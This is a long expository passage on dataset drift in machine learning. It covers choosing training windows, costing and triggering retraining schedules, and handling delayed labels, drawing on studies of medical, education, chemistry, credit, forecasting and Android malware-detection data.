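The result matters less to a developer who retrains often. A hospital that refits its lung cancer model every year would never reach the four-year gap at which logistic regression starts to outperform the neural network, so the neural network might still be the better choice. The same holds for the national COVID-19 data if the hospital retrains at least every six months. But medical models often stay in use for a long time. Zhou and colleagues note that doctors still use risk scores developed years or decades ago.

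### How many years of students to use

EMDOT tests many deployment dates but only one length of window. Yao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When the Past Misleads*, did the opposite. They kept the test year fixed and lengthened the training window one year at a time. (This is a different Yao from the first author of the Wild-Time benchmark.)

Yao, Tang and colleagues used data on 1,307,789 students who started at 23 community colleges in one southern US state between 2010 and 2021. Their model predicts whether a student who enters in the autumn will re-enrol at the same college the next autumn. For each college, they tested on the students who started in 2021. They trained on the 2020 entrants alone, then on those from 2019 and 2020, and so on back to 2010.

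The colleges followed three patterns:

- At some, the AUC hardly changed as the window grew.
- At others, it rose slowly but steadily.
- At the rest, it rose at first and then fell as still older students came in.

In the third pattern, which the theory predicts under drift, the best window falls between the shortest and the longest. Comparing only the one-year and eleven-year windows would not reveal it.

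One test year is weak evidence about any single college. The 2021 students entered during the pandemic, and older training data that made predictions worse at a college that year might improve them in another.

### Concept shift does the damage in a simulation

Yao, Tang and colleagues simulated 50 periods of 5,000 cases each to find out which kind of change makes old data harmful. Each case had 19 inputs, and a logistic formula with one weight per input gave the probability of the outcome. They produced covariate shift by moving the averages of the inputs a little in each period, and concept shift by moving the weights in a straight line from one set of values to another. They then trained a logistic regression on more and more past periods and tested it on a fixed later one.

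| What changes over time | AUC as the training window grows |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Rises slightly at first, then flat |
| Inputs only (covariate shift) | Flat |
| Weights only (concept shift) | Stable at first, then falls steadily |
| Both | Falls, but less than with concept shift alone |

With concept shift, a model trained on all 49 periods before the last one learns weights from roughly halfway along the line, but the test cases follow the weights at the end. The extra cases can't make up for this, because 5,000 are already plenty for estimating 19 weights. For the same reason, adding cases hardly raises the AUC when the data don't change over time.

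Yao, Tang and colleagues measured concept shift with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. They calculated the divergence between the outcome probabilities under the training weights and those under the test weights, then regressed the AUC on it. With concept shift as the only predictor, the coefficient was −0.40, so an increase of 0.1 in the divergence was associated with an AUC about 0.04 lower. With covariate shift as the only predictor, the coefficient was −0.0001, indistinguishable from zero.

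Covariate shift had almost no effect largely because of how the simulation was designed. The simulated outcomes come from a logistic formula, which logistic regression can represent exactly, and covariate shift harms a model only where it was already wrong. If the simulated relationship had been curved and the fitted model straight, changing the inputs could also have lowered the AUC. The simulation still shows that concept shift is enough to make old data harmful, even when the model has the right form.

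### The same question on the real students

In real data nobody knows the true weights, so Yao, Tang and colleagues estimated concept shift from the records. For each student, they estimated the probability of re-enrolling from the outcomes of the most similar students (a nearest-neighbour method). They compared the probabilities in the training years with those in 2021. A change in the student body also changes who counts as similar, so they removed the part of the difference that covariate shift could predict.

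Across all colleges and window lengths combined, neither concept shift nor covariate shift had a statistically significant effect on AUC. When the training sets were split into three groups by size, the effect of concept shift became more negative from the smallest group to the largest, where the coefficient was −0.54 (p = 0.003). The paper's explanation is that small training sets give noisy AUCs, which hide the effect of the shift.

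That explanation is plausible and fits the theory that drift dominates only once sampling error is small. But they split the data only after finding nothing in the overall test. There are also at most 253 combinations of college and window (23 colleges times 11 starting years), and each college's windows overlap heavily and share a test year. The p-value therefore probably overstates the strength of the evidence.

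In the larger training sets, the interaction between concept shift and covariate shift was positive. Because the outcome is AUC, this means that concept shift did less harm when covariate shift was also large. That would match the simulation by Yao, Tang and colleagues, where the AUC fell less when both shifts occurred. They, however, interpret the positive interaction as the two shifts compounding each other's damage.

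### Unequal effects on groups of students

Old data can also help one group of people while harming another. In a further simulation, Yao, Tang and colleagues fitted a single model to two groups, letting the weights change for one and keeping them constant for the other. As the training window grew, the AUC rose for the stable group and fell for the other, because the older periods pulled the model's shared weights towards values that were still right for the stable group. The gap between the two AUCs therefore widened. Covariate shift in one group did not change the gap.

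When the cases were divided by two attributes into four groups, changes in the same direction could narrow the gaps between the groups, while changes in opposite directions could widen them.

The researchers divided the real students into four groups by gender and underrepresented-minority status, and measured the gap between the highest and lowest group AUC. The more the groups differed in concept shift, the wider this gap was (coefficient 0.56, p = 0.002). Differences in covariate shift had no detectable effect (0.006, p = 0.92). No group was worst off at every college, so an institution would have to check its own records to see which group is. More history could improve the average over all students while making predictions worse for one group.

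### Chemical reactions

Bradshaw, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging reaction prediction models to generalize to novel chemistry*, used a same-size control with a much larger model and a longer period. Their data are 2.8 million chemical reactions from US patents, and the task is to predict each reaction's main product from its ingredients. The model is a Transformer, the type of network behind language models, and it reads and writes molecules as text.

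They trained models with cutoffs from 1996 to 2020 and tested each on 3,000 held-out reactions from every year. In one version, every training set had just under 250,000 reactions, drawn from all the years up to the cutoff. In the other, each model trained on everything available, 2.26 million reactions for the 2020 cutoff. They did not train any model on recent data alone, so the experiment covers only the F − S half of the comparison.

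More data raised accuracy, so 250,000 reactions were not enough for this model. Both versions of the experiment also tested how newer data affected predictions for old reactions. When the training sets were the same size, models with early cutoffs did better on reactions from 1975–1990 than models with late cutoffs. This difference disappeared when the models trained on all the data, so the later models had done worse only because a fixed number of reactions had to cover more years.

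Accuracy fell steadily as the gap after the training cutoff grew, though the 1996 model still predicted some reactions correctly almost 25 years later. Part of the fall came from reactions that were largely missing from the training data. Chemists first reported the Buchwald–Hartwig reaction, which joins carbon and nitrogen atoms, in 1994, and the 1996 training set contained a single example. The 1996 model correctly predicted 5.2 percent of about 16,000 such reactions, while models with later cutoffs, trained on many more examples, correctly predicted over 60 percent. For a new type of reaction like this one, a long training history helps little unless it includes recent years.

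Bradshaw and colleagues also found that random splits overstate accuracy for a reason unrelated to time. A patent often lists many similar reactions, and a random split puts some of them in the training set and some in the test set. Accuracy was 65 percent with a random split, 58 percent when they kept each patent's reactions on the same side of the split, and 55 percent when they did this for each author's reactions. In a time split, every future patent is new to the model. If the test data from the training period had included reactions from patents in the training set, accuracy would have dropped sharply at the cutoff, and the drop would have looked like an effect of age. They therefore held out whole patents in every test year.

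In some fields a gap does little harm. *When Does Context Help?* (2026) tested drug discovery models trained on measurements up to 2020 from ChEMBL, a database of how molecules act on biological targets. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.85 in every year from 2021 to 2024, with no downward trend. This doesn't rule out a drop at the cutoff or a gain from newer data, but it gives little reason to hurry with retraining.

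### What predicted the winner

The amount of data mattered most clearly, but the total number of cases is a poor guide. In the EMDOT tables, the number of cases with the rarer outcome in an average window sorts the datasets better. (The figures below divide each dataset's total evenly over its periods, and the actual training sets were smaller because some cases went to validation and testing.)

| Data | Rarer outcome in an average four-period window | Did extra cases help beyond the window's size? |
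|---|---|---|
| Regional COVID-19 | 250 deaths | Yes |
| Intensive care | 1,100 deaths | Yes |
| Liver waiting list | 1,400 deaths | Yes |
| Lung cancer | 5,100 survivors | Little |
| Breast cancer | 8,500 deaths | Little |
| Colon cancer | 12,200 deaths | Little |
| National COVID-19 | 28,300 deaths | No |

The liver data have four times as many patients as the regional COVID-19 data, but so few of the liver patients died that training on the full history still worked better. The dividing line between 1,400 and 5,100 applies to logistic regression on these tables. A larger model needs far more, as the chemistry results show, and extra cases also helped DenseNet on the X-rays.

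Training on a recent window outperforms training on the full history only if there are enough recent cases and the relation between inputs and outcome changes (concept shift) quickly enough that old cases make predictions worse. The breast and colon cancer data had plenty of recent cases, but the window did not improve predictions. The national COVID-19 data probably met both conditions, although Zhou and colleagues did not measure concept shift directly. They expect windows to do well in fast-changing settings with simple models, few inputs and a lot of data, but only one of their eight datasets supports this.

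Companies with very large datasets often train on a period between the full history and only the most recent data. The online bank Revolut trained a model on 24 billion events, such as payments and app use, from 26 million customers, for tasks including credit scoring and fraud detection. In *PRAGMA*, Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026) write that they used 25 months of data because older events may reflect products and habits that no longer exist, while too short a range would leave out less common patterns. In the stock volatility forecasts by Jeong and colleagues, the ten-week window that performed worse than gradually declining weights contained only about 50 trading days.

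Customers' habits can change faster at one online shop than at another. *Is Sliding Window All You Need?* (2026) compares ways of training a model to predict a customer's next item. On Retailrocket, a dataset of activity at an online shop, repeated training on older interactions could still help because customers' histories were short and coherent. The paper suggests prioritizing recent interactions when histories are long and interests drift.

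The remaining condition is whether old circumstances return. The 2003 change in the cancer registries happened only once, but shopping seasons return every year. According to *Memento* (2026), Meta's advertising models, which train on rolling windows, lose accuracy on seasonal shoppers and on people who buy a product infrequently. A longer window would bring back the missing cases, but it would also add many useless old ones and require more computation for training. Memento instead searches the old data for the examples most relevant to current users and adds only those to the training set.

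## How often to retrain

Each retraining takes computing time and staff to collect, clean and check the new data, and the new model can turn out worse than the old one. But if a developer waits, the old model's errors usually grow.

### The cost balance

Suppose that a lender pays c for each retraining, and that each month of a model's age adds L to the monthly cost of its wrong predictions. If the lender retrains every k months, the model's age runs from 0 to k − 1 months and averages (k − 1)/2. The cost per month is

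c/k + L(k − 1)/2,

and setting its derivative with respect to k to zero gives the best interval:

k* = √(2c/L).

For example, with invented figures of $80,000 for c and $10,000 for L, the best interval is four months.

| Months between retrainings | Retraining cost per month | Ageing cost per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
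| 5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 8.0 |

Retraining every month costs more than twice as much as retraining every four months, and as much as retraining every 16 months. The lender can work with rough estimates, since intervals of three or five months cost at most 5 percent more than the best interval, four months. If it overestimates c by a factor of four, it retrains every eight months and pays 4.5 instead of 3.5.

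L should include only the retraining gain, because counting the whole fall in the score would make the lender retrain too often. L also grows with the number of predictions. A lender with four times as many applicants loses four times as much for each month the model ages, so it should retrain twice as often if each retraining costs the same.

### When the loss does not grow steadily

The formula only works if each month of age degrades the model by about the same amount, which was not the case in *Prediction of GPU Failures Under Deep Learning Workloads* (2022). The paper compares retraining intervals of one to nine days for a model that always trains on the latest 15 days of data. Retraining every three days gave about the same precision as retraining daily, but precision dropped significantly at intervals of five days or more. With a curve like this, the developer should retrain just before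 the drop.

When data change suddenly, the loss jumps instead of growing gradually, and a model trained the day before the change is as outdated as one trained a year earlier. *Optimal Resource Allocation for ML Model Training and Deployment under Concept Drift* (Beytur, Vikalo and colleagues, 2025) studies a company with a limited computing budget whose data change abruptly at random times. In the paper's setup, the loss stays constant between changes unless the company trains, and each additional unit of training reduces the loss by less than the one before.

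One proof shows that training at full speed right after a change and then stopping is a company's best fixed plan only if the expected remaining life of the current conditions does not grow as they last longer. If conditions that have already lasted a long time tend to last even longer, the company should save some of its budget for them, because some early training is wasted on conditions that soon disappear. The proof assumes that data from the new conditions are available immediately.

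### Models that hardly age

Sometimes L is close to zero. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, used two datasets to test how often a retailer needs to retrain models that forecast sales of individual products. The first contains daily sales of 28,298 product-store combinations at Walmart between 2011 and 2016. The second contains weekly sales of 15,053 products from 46 mostly online retailers between 2020 and 2024.

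Zanotti compared ten kinds of model, from linear regression to recent neural networks, over one test year per dataset. Retraining schedules ranged from weekly, which Zanotti calls continuous, to no retraining during the year. Each model produced a point forecast (a single number) and a range of likely values. Retailers use the range to decide how much spare stock to hold.

| | Daily data | Weekly data |
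|---|---|---|
| Point accuracy with less retraining | Almost unchanged | Slightly better |
| Accuracy of the ranges with less retraining | Gradually worse, by at most 5 to 6 percent | Better at first, worse beyond about four weeks |
| Estimated computing cost, weekly retraining | $750,000 | $250,000 |
| Estimated computing cost, no retraining | $250,000 | $15,000 |

Even without any retraining, the point forecasts of most models lost less than 5 percent of their accuracy. Zanotti estimated costs by measuring computing time and scaling it up to a retailer with 200,000 products in 5,000 stores, about the size of Walmart, at $3.50 per hour of cloud computing. Retraining monthly instead of weekly often cut computing time by 75 percent, although on the daily data the reduction for neural networks levelled off at about half.

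Zanotti estimated the cost of computing but not the cost of forecast errors. For a retailer as large as Walmart, slightly worse stock decisions could easily cost more than the $500,000 saved. The study therefore supports less frequent retraining more clearly for point forecasts, whose accuracy hardly changed, than for forecast ranges. Zanotti recommends monthly retraining when the ranges matter.

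All the models in the study are global, meaning that each one learns from all the products at once. They probably lose accuracy more slowly as a result. Zanotti had at least two years of daily data for each of tens of thousands of products, so another week of sales adds at most 1 percent to the data and hardly changes the model. A model fitted to one product has much less data, and a few unusual weeks can change it noticeably.

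Global models also use recent sales as inputs, so if a product becomes more popular, its forecast rises without retraining. The relation between recent and future sales can still go out of date, and Zanotti attributes the good results partly to stable demand in both datasets. A shock that changed how people shop could make the same models lose accuracy quickly.

Retraining can also make forecasts less stable, which is a problem for a planner who has already ordered stock. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) found that retraining global models less often did not harm forecast stability and may have improved it.

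### Schedules and triggers

The simplest policy is to retrain at a fixed interval, which the developer can choose with the formula above. This requires no monitoring, but the developer retrains just as often when the data changes slowly as when it changes quickly.

Another policy is to retrain when the inputs change:

1. Keep a sample of the inputs that the model trained on.
2. In each period, compare the new inputs with this sample using a statistical test.
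3. Retrain if the difference exceeds a threshold.

This policy doesn't have to wait for outcomes. A trigger on performance does:

1. Collect the outcomes of cases that the model has already predicted.
2. Calculate its error on the latest ones.
3. Retrain if the error exceeds a threshold, or if a forecast of future errors shows that a new model would save more than it costs.

Both triggers need a threshold, and *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) says that teams often choose one because it seems reasonable or matches their past practice. It proposes basing the threshold on costs instead. Retrain if

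probability that the data have changed > cost of a retraining ÷ cost of missing a change.

For example, if retraining costs $80,000 and a missed change would cost $400,000, the lender should retrain once the probability of a change exceeds 20 percent. If a missed change would cost only $100,000, the lender should wait until the probability exceeds 80 percent.

### Why changed inputs are a poor reason to retrain

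*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that monitoring only the inputs can flag harmless covariate shift and miss concept shift that ruins a model while the inputs stay the same.

Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, found an example of harmless change in a dataset of 590,000 transactions labelled as fraudulent or legitimate. Between the first and second halves of the data, 190 of the 428 inputs shifted significantly, but the model's performance did not fall consistently. With so many transactions, a statistical test can detect differences too small to matter.

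A trigger that monitors inputs can also miss changes that call for retraining. In *Entropy Production in Machine Learning Under Fokker-Planck Probability Flow* (2026), such a trigger performed almost as well as daily retraining on artificial, financial and web-traffic data, with only a small fraction of the retrainings. On heart recordings, it did substantially worse than daily retraining. According to the paper, the important changes were in how each type of heartbeat looked in the recordings, while the overall mix of inputs changed too little to set off the trigger.

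Inputs can also change because of a fault. If a hospital's software stops filling in the field for smoking status, a model retrained on the blank field learns to ignore smoking, and keeps ignoring it after someone fixes the software. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* that retraining in such cases is a mistake, although a drift detector may be unable to distinguish the fault from a real change.

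An input trigger can still save money if it happens to suit the data. Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining*, trained random forests to predict failures of hard drives at the storage company Backblaze and of computing jobs at Alibaba and Google. They compared a fixed schedule (monthly for Backblaze, weekly for Alibaba and daily for Google) with retraining only when a test found that the inputs had changed. They tried three versions of the test:

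- one on all the inputs,
- one on a smaller number of combinations of the inputs,
- one on only the inputs that mattered most to the model.

The table shows the energy used to train on a recent window of data and to test for changes. The trigger in each row is the version that Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues found best for that dataset.

| Data | Period | Fixed schedule | Best trigger | Energy saved |
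|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backblaze hard drives | 6 months | 6.3 kJ | 5.9 kJ | 6% |
| Alibaba jobs | 1 month | 191.3 kJ | 106.9 kJ | 44% |
| Google jobs | 2 weeks | 427.0 kJ | 393.7 kJ | 8% |

These triggers kept the AUC about as high as the fixed schedule did. But the test on all inputs, which was the best on the Google data, never triggered retraining on the Alibaba data. The model's AUC there stayed at least 4 points below the retrained models'. The other two tests triggered retraining so often on the Google data that they used more energy than daily retraining. A developer would have to pick the right test in advance, and Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues conclude that no single technique is best everywhere.

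The tests used less than 4 percent of the energy. Training on a recent window instead of the full history saved up to 25 percent, with AUC differences of at most 1.5 points. The absolute savings are tiny, since a year of daily retraining on the Google data would use about 3 kilowatt-hours. The same percentage savings would matter for much larger models, but at this size the cost of retraining is mostly staff time, which the study did not measure.

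### Can triggers beat a schedule?

A trigger that leads to fewer retrainings than a frequent schedule will usually use fewer resources. But this is evidence that its timing is useful only if it also outperforms a schedule with the same number of retrainings.

Dasari made this comparison on a stream of 10,000 artificial cases, with the same limit of 5, 10 or 20 retrainings for each policy. The rule that determined the correct answers changed halfway through, either suddenly, gradually, or by switching back and forth every 1,000 cases. One trigger fired when the error on the last 200 cases exceeded 27 percent. The other was ADWIN, a standard drift detector that tests for a significant difference between the older and newer errors in a window. The table shows accuracy after the change for a linear classifier that stays fixed between retrainings.

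| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Repeated switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error above 27% | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The fixed schedule beat both triggers by 9 to 16 points after a sudden or gradual change. The triggers did better under repeated switching, but this difference could be due to chance.

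The error trigger failed mostly because it fired too early. The normal error rate was about 24 percent, so random variation sometimes pushed the error above 27 percent. When new models took effect quickly, the trigger used an average of 11.7 retrainings before the change and none after it. ADWIN retrained too rarely. A gradual change never produced a sharp enough contrast between old and new errors to trigger it, and it used only 30 percent of its allowed retrainings.

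A strict limit on retrainings makes false alarms very harmful, because they use up the retrainings needed when the real change comes. In practice, a company could usually pay for one more. The schedule also did best on average when Dasari tested network-intrusion data and loans from the online lender LendingClub. These results are weaker evidence, though, because Dasari added artificial changes to both datasets and had only three versions of each stream.

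The delay between the decision to retrain and the launch of the new model matters too. Dasari did not let a retraining start while another was under way. When a retraining took 520 steps and the schedule called for one every 500, every other retraining was skipped. The same restriction helped the error trigger after a sudden change, because long delays kept it from using up its retrainings early, and accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent.

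Dasari also let the model learn from each case as soon as its outcome arrived, in addition to any full retraining. With these updates, the choice of retraining policy made no practical difference in any of 54 comparisons, and models that were never fully retrained did as well as the rest. This approach depends on getting outcomes immediately, and a linear model is especially easy to update one case at a time.

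### A credit model over nine years

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, combined input and performance triggers on 1.35 million loans. They trained gradient-boosted trees to predict default on loans issued through 2009, then tested four policies on each year's loans from 2010 to 2018. Retraining used data from the three preceding years. Recalibration kept the model and adjusted its predicted probabilities to match the previous year's defaults.

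The trigger compared each year's loans with those of recent years. If the inputs had changed moderately and the probabilities had become unreliable, it called for recalibration. If the inputs had changed a lot, it called for retraining, plus recalibration if performance had also become poor. Rahman and Tabassum counted a retraining as 5 cost units and a recalibration as 1.

| Policy | Average AUC | Average calibration error | Cost |
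|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 45 |
| Trigger | 0.641 | 0.032 | 12 |

The trigger achieved about 60 percent of the AUC gain from yearly retraining at roughly a quarter of the cost. It led to one retraining and two recalibrations, which should cost 7 units at the stated prices. The other 5 units of its total cost may be for the initial training, which is not included in the cost of the model without updates.

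Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how much money a lender loses when the AUC is 0.02 lower, which Rahman and Tabassum did not estimate. They also did not test any schedule between yearly retraining and no retraining. Retraining once, after a few years, might have worked as well as the trigger.

Several of Rahman and Tabassum's choices favour the trigger. They chose its thresholds using results from the same years on which they tested it, and they assumed that all the defaults in a year are known by the end of that year, which is unrealistic for loans. They emphasise that performance varied less from year to year with the trigger than with yearly retraining (0.029 against 0.031 on their measure), but the confidence intervals overlap almost completely.

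Recalibration made the probabilities more accurate on average, but performance varied more from year to year than with no updates. Rahman and Tabassum suggest that a flexible correction fitted to a single year can pick up that year's noise.

### Checking a new model before using it

Retraining can make a model worse, so some companies try a new model on a small share of cases before switching to it. Sadeghian and colleagues built this practice into a policy that retrains only if a detector signals a change, enough recent outcomes are available and the model's performance has fallen. If only some of these conditions hold, the policy alerts a person instead. Each new model must pass a two-stage trial, and if it fails, the policy restores the old one.

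They expected this policy to do at least as well as simpler ones everywhere, but tests on 13 data streams, eight of them real, contradicted this. When the penalty for retraining was small, policies that retrained frequently had the best results. When that penalty was no greater than the penalty for one wrong prediction, dropping the trial improved the result on 11 of the 13 streams, since the trial keeps the old model in use for longer.

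At higher retraining costs, the cautious policy did better on four streams than a fixed schedule, a simple detector or no retraining, but only within a limited range of costs on each stream. Before a real change had happened, it retrained between an eighth and a third as often as the simple detector. On a stream with corrupted data, which the policy should have handled well, it returned to the old model as intended but still did worse than policies that kept retraining.

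### Forecasting whether retraining will pay

Most triggers don't take the cost of retraining into account. The method CARA, from *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023), does so by weighing the cost of using a stale model against the cost of retraining. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, criticise it for assuming that the task stays equally difficult and that the data hardly change. Their own method, UPF, forecasts the performance of both the current model and models that do not exist yet:

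1. Fill in a score matrix with the errors of models from past periods.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts each cell from the training date, the test date, the gap between them and the size of the latest change in the inputs.
3. Use it to forecast the missing cells for the coming periods, with a range of uncertainty.
4. Add up the expected costs of retraining now and of keeping the current model, including later retrainings, and choose the cheaper option.

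The method compares the 95th percentile of each predicted total cost, the level that the cost is predicted to exceed only 5 percent of the time. This cautious rule did better than comparing medians on five of six datasets.

Regol and colleagues express the total cost over T periods as

α · (number of retrainings) + sum of the error rates in all periods,

where α is the cost of a retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong. They also derive a limit on the number of retrainings, r*, in the cheapest schedule. Let L now be the largest difference in error rate, on the same test period, between two models trained one period apart. Then

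r* ≤ T − √(α/L).

After r retrainings, the next one replaces a model that is at most about T − r periods old, and the new model stays in use for at most about T − r periods. Another retraining can therefore save at most L(T − r)², so it is not worthwhile once this bound falls below α. With T = 8, L = 0.02 and α = 0.32, the limit is four retrainings in eight periods.

The limit is only a rough guide. On one artificial dataset, the cheapest schedule had no retraining once α reached about 0.5, but the formula ruled out retraining only above 0.96. When retraining is almost free, the limit can also be one too low, because the formula allows at most T − 1 retrainings and retraining in all T periods may be best. In practice, L is also an estimate.

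Regol and colleagues tested UPF on five real and two artificial datasets. UPF learned from seven periods, then made retraining decisions for the next eight. The table shows the cost summed over a range of values of α, so lower is better. The last column shows the cost of the best schedule in hindsight.

| Data | Best drift detector | Best version of CARA | UPF | Best schedule in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
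| Electricity prices | 2.810 | 2.715 | 2.578 | 2.422 |
| Flight delays | 2.635 | 2.275 | 2.287 | 2.230 |
| Wildlife photos | 3.737 | 3.753 | 3.050 | 2.497 |
| Fake reviews | 0.130 | 0.129 | 0.129 | 0.128 |
| Video game reviews | 0.322 | 0.320 | 0.319 | 0.317 |
| Artificial, inputs change | 0.389 | 0.384 | 0.383 | 0.372 |
| Artificial, correct rule changes | 0.075 | 0.073 | 0.067 | 0.063 |

UPF had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets, and CARA was slightly ahead on flight delays. UPF's lead was large on the wildlife photos, where Regol and colleagues ran only three trials, and very small on both sets of reviews.

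On the electricity data, UPF retrained too rarely when the retraining cost was low. With α = 0.1, the best schedule retrained 5.6 times on average and reached 83 percent accuracy, while UPF retrained 2.5 times and reached 75 percent. UPF still had a lower cost than the drift detectors and CARA. With α = 0.9, UPF almost never retrained, which was the right decision. Its cost was 2.69, compared with 2.78 for CARA and 2.68 for the best schedule. But CARA never retrained, so its cost should have equalled that of the best schedule. The gap between CARA and the best schedule is as large as UPF's lead over CARA, so that lead is little evidence of how good UPF's decisions were at α = 0.9.

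The method needs a history of models and scores. Regol and colleagues report good results with fewer than seven earlier periods, but a lender that trains one model a year would still need several years of records before it could forecast the value of the next retraining.

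## Retraining when labels are late, scarce or changed by the model

Most retraining experiments assume the developer knows the correct outcome, or label, of every past case. In practice, an outcome may take years to arrive, an expert may have to determine it by hand, or it may depend on how people responded to the model's prediction.

### Waiting for outcomes

Let d be the number of months between a case and its outcome. On the day a developer retrains, the newest case with a known outcome is already d months old, so even a brand-new model starts with a temporal gap of d. Retraining every k months adds the average model age from the cost formula, (k − 1)/2, so the average gap is

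d + (k − 1)/2.

More frequent retraining reduces only the second part. The table compares a lender, which waits a year to see who defaults, with a hospital, which predicts whether cancer patients will survive for five years.

| | Average gap, yearly retraining | Average gap, monthly retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Loan default (d = 12) | 17.5 months | 12 months |
| Five-year survival (d = 60) | 65.5 months | 60 months |

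Monthly retraining shortens the lender's average gap by almost a third but the hospital's by only 8 percent. If performance falls by the same amount with each month of age, the label delay adds a fixed amount to the monthly loss and doesn't change the best retraining interval. If most of the loss comes in the first year after the training cutoff, the lender has that loss however often it retrains.

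A lender might try to avoid the wait by counting every recent loan that hasn't defaulted yet as a good one. Suppose 8 percent of borrowers default within a year but only 1 percent within three months. Three-month-old loans would look eight times safer than they are, and the model would learn that anything common among recent applicants, such as a new type of job, protects against default.

Using the same early outcome for all loans, such as a missed payment in the first three months, is safer. This cuts the delay to three months, but the model predicts early missed payments instead of defaults. The relation between the two can also change, for example if the lender starts offering payment holidays.

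The hospital can shorten its wait by splitting the five years into one-year steps. The chance of surviving five years is the chance of surviving the first year, times the chance that a first-year survivor also survives the second, and so on. With invented figures,

0.80 × 0.88 × 0.92 × 0.94 × 0.95 ≈ 0.58.

The hospital can estimate each factor from the patients who went through that step most recently. If a new drug raises first-year survival to 0.88, the estimate of five-year survival rises to 0.64 after about a year, whereas the hospital would have to wait at least five years to see the change in complete five-year records. This assumes that patients whom the drug saved in the first year will do as well later as earlier survivors did. If the drug only postpones some deaths, 0.64 is too high.

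The definition of an outcome can also change. In 2016, new international guidelines defined sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, by organ dysfunction instead of general signs of inflammation. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, reports that models trained on the old definition perform erratically against the new one. If old records contain the required measurements, a hospital can relabel them by the new definition instead of waiting for new patients.

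### A realistic test for malware detectors

In malware detection, labels are both late and scarce. Researchers usually take them from VirusTotal, a service that checks each file with many antivirus programs. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) counts an Android app as malware if at least four programs flag it and as harmless if none does, and leaves out the rest. It cites Miller and colleagues, who found that these verdicts take about a year to settle and estimated that an average company can label only about 80 files a day by hand.

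Kan and colleagues collected 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10 percent of them malware, and set three rules for a realistic test:

- Every training app must be older than every test app.
- The malware and the harmless apps in each test period must come from the same months. Otherwise a detector can learn to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by whether they use a recent Android function.
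- The share of malware in the test data must match the share in actual use, which Kan and colleagues put at about 10 percent for Android.

The third rule matters because F1 depends on the share of malware among the test apps. Suppose a detector catches 70 percent of malware and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless apps. If 10 percent of the test apps are malware, about 61 percent of its alarms are correct and its F1 is 0.65. If 90 percent are malware, nearly all of its alarms are correct and its F1 is 0.82.

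Kan and colleagues tested two detectors that use the same yes-or-no features of an app's code, such as whether the app asks for permission to send text messages. Drebin is a linear classifier, and DeepDrebin is a neural network. With apps from all five years mixed at random, Drebin had an F1 score of 0.85 and DeepDrebin 0.84. With all three rules in force, training on apps from 2014 and testing on apps from 2015–2018, the scores were 0.47 and 0.36. When Kan and colleagues kept the correct time order but raised the malware share to 90 percent in both training and test data, Drebin's score rose to 0.80.

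Breaking a rule can make the score too high or too low. When the malware and the harmless apps came from different periods, Drebin's F1 was 0.30, lower than in the realistic test.

### How F1 falls over four years

To summarise a detector's scores over time, Kan and colleagues use the area under time, or AUT. If f(k) is the score in month k and there are N test months,

AUT = [1/(N − 1)] · Σ [f(k) + f(k+1)]/2,

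where the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. The score lies between 0 and 1. A detector with monthly F1 scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 has an AUT of 0.6. The table gives the AUT for each test year, with no updates after 2014.

| Detector | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.49 |

The two detectors performed almost equally over the four years, but DeepDrebin was better in the second year and worse in the third. Drebin's AUT also varied widely within years. It stayed at about 0.75 for the first nine months, dropped to 0.62 in the next three, and reached 0.31 at the start of the third year. It recovered to 0.55 in the summer of 2018 and then fell to 0.14 in the last three months. A few of these swings may be noise, since Chow and colleagues found only 75 apps, malicious and harmless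 combined, for December 2016.

Most of the performance loss came from malware that the detectors missed. Over the four years, Drebin missed 13,251 malicious apps and raised 3,201 false alarms. Chow and colleagues found that new malware families, groups of closely related malicious programs, steadily replaced older ones in this dataset. The 2014 training data therefore contained no relatives of much of the later malware.

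### Windows and PDF malware

Kan and colleagues repeated the test on Windows programs and PDF documents. For Windows programs, they trained on the first three months of 2017 and tested on the next 21 months. The AUT was 0.80, compared with 0.61 for Drebin over its first 24 months. For PDF documents, they trained on four weeks of 2012 and tested on the next ten weeks, and the AUT was 0.97.

They attribute the difference to how quickly each system changes. Android and its app markets change quickly, whereas Windows has longer development cycles and the PDF format is stable. Many malicious PDFs also rely on embedded JavaScript, which may make them easier to recognise.

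The comparison doesn't isolate these causes, though. Ten weeks is too short to show much ageing, and Drebin's performance hardly dropped on Android in its first nine months. The Windows data also contain only malware that at least 40 antivirus programs had flagged, ten times the minimum for Android.

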